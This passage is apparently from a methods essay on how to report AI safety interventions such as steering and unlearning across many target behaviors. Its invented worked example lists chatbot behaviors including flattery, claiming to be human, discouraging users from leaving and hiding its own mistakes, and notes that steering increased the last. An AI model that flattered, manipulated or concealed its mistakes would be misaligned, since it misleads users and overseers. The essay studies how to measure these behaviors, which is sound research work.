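| The result for every target | Overlooking effects that cancel out in the average |
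| The spread across targets and a prediction interval | Treating a precise average as a precise forecast for a new target |
| The worst target | Losing a serious failure among many successes |
| The weight of each target in the average | Letting an arbitrary mix of targets decide the headline |

A good description of the population lets a reader decide whether an untested target belongs to it. "Alignment" is too vague for this, but "behaviors that this company's usage policy forbids" is specific enough. Kapoor and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes start with the data they have and then work out which population it can represent. An unlearning paper that tested only biology and cybersecurity could therefore limit its claim to those two subjects without running new experiments.

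The list of possible targets can be unrepresentative even if researchers test everything on it. *The UCR Time Series Archive* acknowledges that its collection leans toward the lead researcher's interests, including insects and astronomy, and toward data that were easy to obtain. Tan et al. and Wu et al. already name the lists they used and draw at least some of their targets at random. Researchers who pick targets by hand can still name the alternatives they considered.

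Researchers often have good reasons to drop a target. A model can't forget a fact it never learned, and some methods are too slow for large datasets. *The UCR Time Series Archive* praises one team for explaining that it chose 17 datasets because they were small enough for a slow algorithm. Readers need to know why researchers dropped targets, how many they dropped, and whether they did so before seeing the results. Xu and colleagues recommend separating failed tests from tests that nobody completed, since a missing result isn't a success.

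Tuning is harder to report because researchers may adjust a method many times. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, trait scores generally rose and then fell as steering became stronger, but a few behaviors, mostly formatting, did better with stronger steering. A strength that suits one behavior can therefore be wrong for another. For their tests of other languages and smaller training sets, Yang and colleagues used one strength per method, which they chose using the same concepts and English prompts on which they evaluated the methods. They acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

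Researchers can avoid this problem by tuning on separate targets. If a method needs new settings for every target, they can tune on separate prompts, as Wu and colleagues did in AxBench, and count the extra tuning as part of the work the method requires. NAAIMES recommends recording each change, its reason and its effect on the results. Such a log would show whether researchers kept adjusting the method until one difficult behavior improved.

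Publishing a result for every target takes little extra work once the experiments are finished. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that a scatter plot can summarize any number of datasets in a small space, and researchers can put the full spreadsheet online. Individual results can also help readers choose a method. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares ways to stop models from relying on misleading cues. For each of eight datasets, the researchers chose the method that had done best on the most similar benchmark. On five of the eight, this worked better than choosing the method with the best average. Eight datasets are too few to settle the question, but readers can't try this approach if a paper reports only an overall average.

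The spread should describe variation between target behaviors. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a steering benchmark, measures how much the effect varies between inputs. That shows whether steering is consistent from one question to the next, but variation between behaviors would need a separate figure. Bean and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues both ask for uncertainty estimates, but their checklists don't specifically call for a prediction interval for a new target.

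Research on misleading cues often reports accuracy for the group on which a model does worst, and safety papers could report an intervention's score on its worst target. Xu and colleagues similarly count removal as successful only if the remaining influence stays below a limit in every required test, not just on average. However, the worst score tends to get worse as researchers add targets, and it usually partly reflects bad luck. Researchers should therefore report the number of targets and retest the worst one with new prompts.

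Finally, researchers must decide how much each target counts. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) reanalyzes one comparison of methods under many combinations of reasonable choices, and finds that any method could achieve almost any rank. The choice of datasets and performance measure affected the rankings most, but the way of combining results also changed some of them. Researchers can address this by choosing the weights in advance and reporting the average under at least one alternative set of weights.

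### One result, reported twice

Suppose researchers invent a new steering method and summarize their results in the usual way:

> Our method makes chatbots safer, reducing unwanted behavior by 42 ± 5 percentage points across three key behaviors.

Now suppose they had tested more behaviors. In this invented example, a company's usage policy lists 80 behaviors its chatbot should avoid. The researchers drew 16 at random, used four to choose the layer and steering strength, and kept 12 for testing. They dropped two of the 12 because the original model showed them in fewer than 2% of its answers, so there was almost nothing to reduce. They tested the other ten with 200 prompts each.

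| Behavior | Before | After | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | 70% | 24% | 46 |
| Insulting the user | 55% | 13% | 42 |
| Claiming to be human | 61% | 23% | 38 |
| Sounding certain without good reason | 64% | 33% | 31 |
| Inventing citations | 52% | 25% | 27 |
| Discouraging the user from leaving | 47% | 23% | 24 |
| Repeating stereotypes | 39% | 21% | 18 |
| Promoting a political party | 33% | 21% | 12 |
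| Revealing private details | 22% | 17% | 5 |
| Hiding its own mistakes | 30% | 38% | −8 |

The original claim used only the first three rows, and its 5-point margin covers only noise from the prompts. The average reduction over all ten behaviors is 23.5 points, with a standard deviation of 17 points between behaviors. The 95% interval for the average runs from about 11 to 36 points, so the method seems to help overall. But the prediction interval for another behavior from the list runs from a 17-point increase to a 64-point reduction. Noise from the prompts accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between behaviors, so adding prompts would barely narrow the prediction interval.

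The worst result is an 8-point rise in hiding mistakes. If the answers before and after steering are independent, this is only about 1.7 standard errors, so the researchers should repeat the test with new prompts before concluding that steering caused it. The reduction in revealing private details was small, but the model did this in only 22% of answers before steering, so even a perfect method couldn't have matched the 46-point reduction in flattery.

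Other reasonable choices give different averages. If the two dropped behaviors count as zero, the average falls to 19.6 points. If flattery gets half the total weight because users encounter it most often, and the rest is split equally among the other nine behaviors, the average rises to 33.5 points. The company may prefer the higher figure if it mainly wants to improve ordinary conversations, but it should say so.

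A claim that reflects the full results would be longer and narrower:

> We tested ten randomly chosen behaviors that the company forbids and that this model shows regularly. Our method reduced nine of them, and the average reduction was 24 points. It may have made the model more likely to hide its mistakes, and its effect on other behaviors is hard to predict.

The company could still use the method against flattery and insults. It would know to check for hidden mistakes first, and to run a separate test before relying on the method for any behavior the researchers hadn't tried.

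### Objections to sampling targets

Safety researchers often care about a short, fixed list of subjects, such as biological weapons alone. If they limit their claims to those subjects, they have no reason to draw subjects at random. A paper that tests only biology can claim that its method removes knowledge of biological weapons, if its tests are good enough, but not that it removes hazardous knowledge in general.

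NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of a statistical guide, makes a similar distinction. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars. NIST advises evaluators to say which they mean. A paper on biological weapons can fix its subject and still test only a sample of the possible questions, so it may need both kinds of error bar.

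A second difficulty is that there is no agreed list of behaviors. Bean and colleagues found that almost half of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested, such as that of harmlessness in alignment. Researchers can still use lists made for other purposes. Bas and Novak took some of their 50 behaviors from the five-factor model, a standard description of personality, so they could test all five of its main traits. Zeng and colleagues built their list of risks from government regulations and company policies. Neither list covers everything people mean by alignment, but each gives readers something definite to check.

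Random sampling can't fix a poorly defined population. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers also need a theoretical reason for their choice of test items. If two teams independently build good tests of the same ability, scores on the two tests should correlate strongly. To apply the same check to interventions, two teams could each write a list of "power-seeking" behaviors and test the same set of steering methods on both lists. If the methods rank very differently on the two lists, a single average for power-seeking probably isn't useful, and the researchers should report results for narrower categories.

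Testing more targets also takes more compute. Researchers can often offset this by using fewer prompts per target, but that helps less if every target requires hours of training. They can also run compute-heavy tests on a smaller sample, as Yang and colleagues did. Using the same sample for every method makes the comparison fairer.

Random selection may work well for such subsets. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) tests several ways to shrink a large benchmark while keeping the average ranks of the methods about the same. Random selection did best, both for the methods used to choose the subset and for held-back methods. A greedy search, which builds a subset by adding whatever looks best at each step, did poorly. But a small subset can still mislead. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites earlier work in which modest changes to the set of tasks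 produced different winners. Even a subset that preserves rankings can give a poor estimate of how often a method succeeds. If researchers can test only three targets, they can still publish the results and limit the claim to those three.

An average can also hide the one failure that matters, which is a more serious problem for safety. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports one case where steering meant to suppress stereotypes did so in models that had only their original training, but mostly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. The overall scores masked this difference. Reporting the result for each target, including the worst, would expose many such failures, but only among the targets researchers tested. If a method fails badly on one target in 100, a random sample of ten will include such a target only about 10% of the time.

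Researchers should therefore add to the random sample some targets on which failure would be especially harmful, or on which they have reason to expect it. They should report these results separately, because including them would make the average depend on how many difficult cases the researchers happened to add. Readers can then use the average to judge how the method usually performs, and the separate results to see whether it fails where failure would do the most damage.

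If everyone tests on the same public list of targets, researchers will gradually develop methods that suit it, even if nobody deliberately tunes to the test. But if every paper draws new targets, a higher score may only mean that the targets were easier. Researchers can largely avoid this trade-off by reporting one result on a shared public list and another on a fresh sample. They should also run older methods on the fresh sample, because the scores in earlier papers come from different targets. This takes more work, but one strong baseline is often enough to show whether the new sample is unusually easy.

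Researchers should choose the random seed for the draw in advance and publish it with the code. Otherwise they could repeat the draw until they got targets they liked. A promise to use every target isn't enough. The maintainers of the UCR archive once gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on all of its datasets, but some users tested on only a few.

An independent organization could instead keep the targets secret until researchers submit their methods. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a program that already tests AI models on data they haven't seen. For safety interventions, the organization would need to hide the target behaviors or facts as well as the test questions. It would also have to provide the examples each method needs for a new target, such as a forget set or pairs of answers for a steering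 vector, and give every method the same time and compute for tuning.
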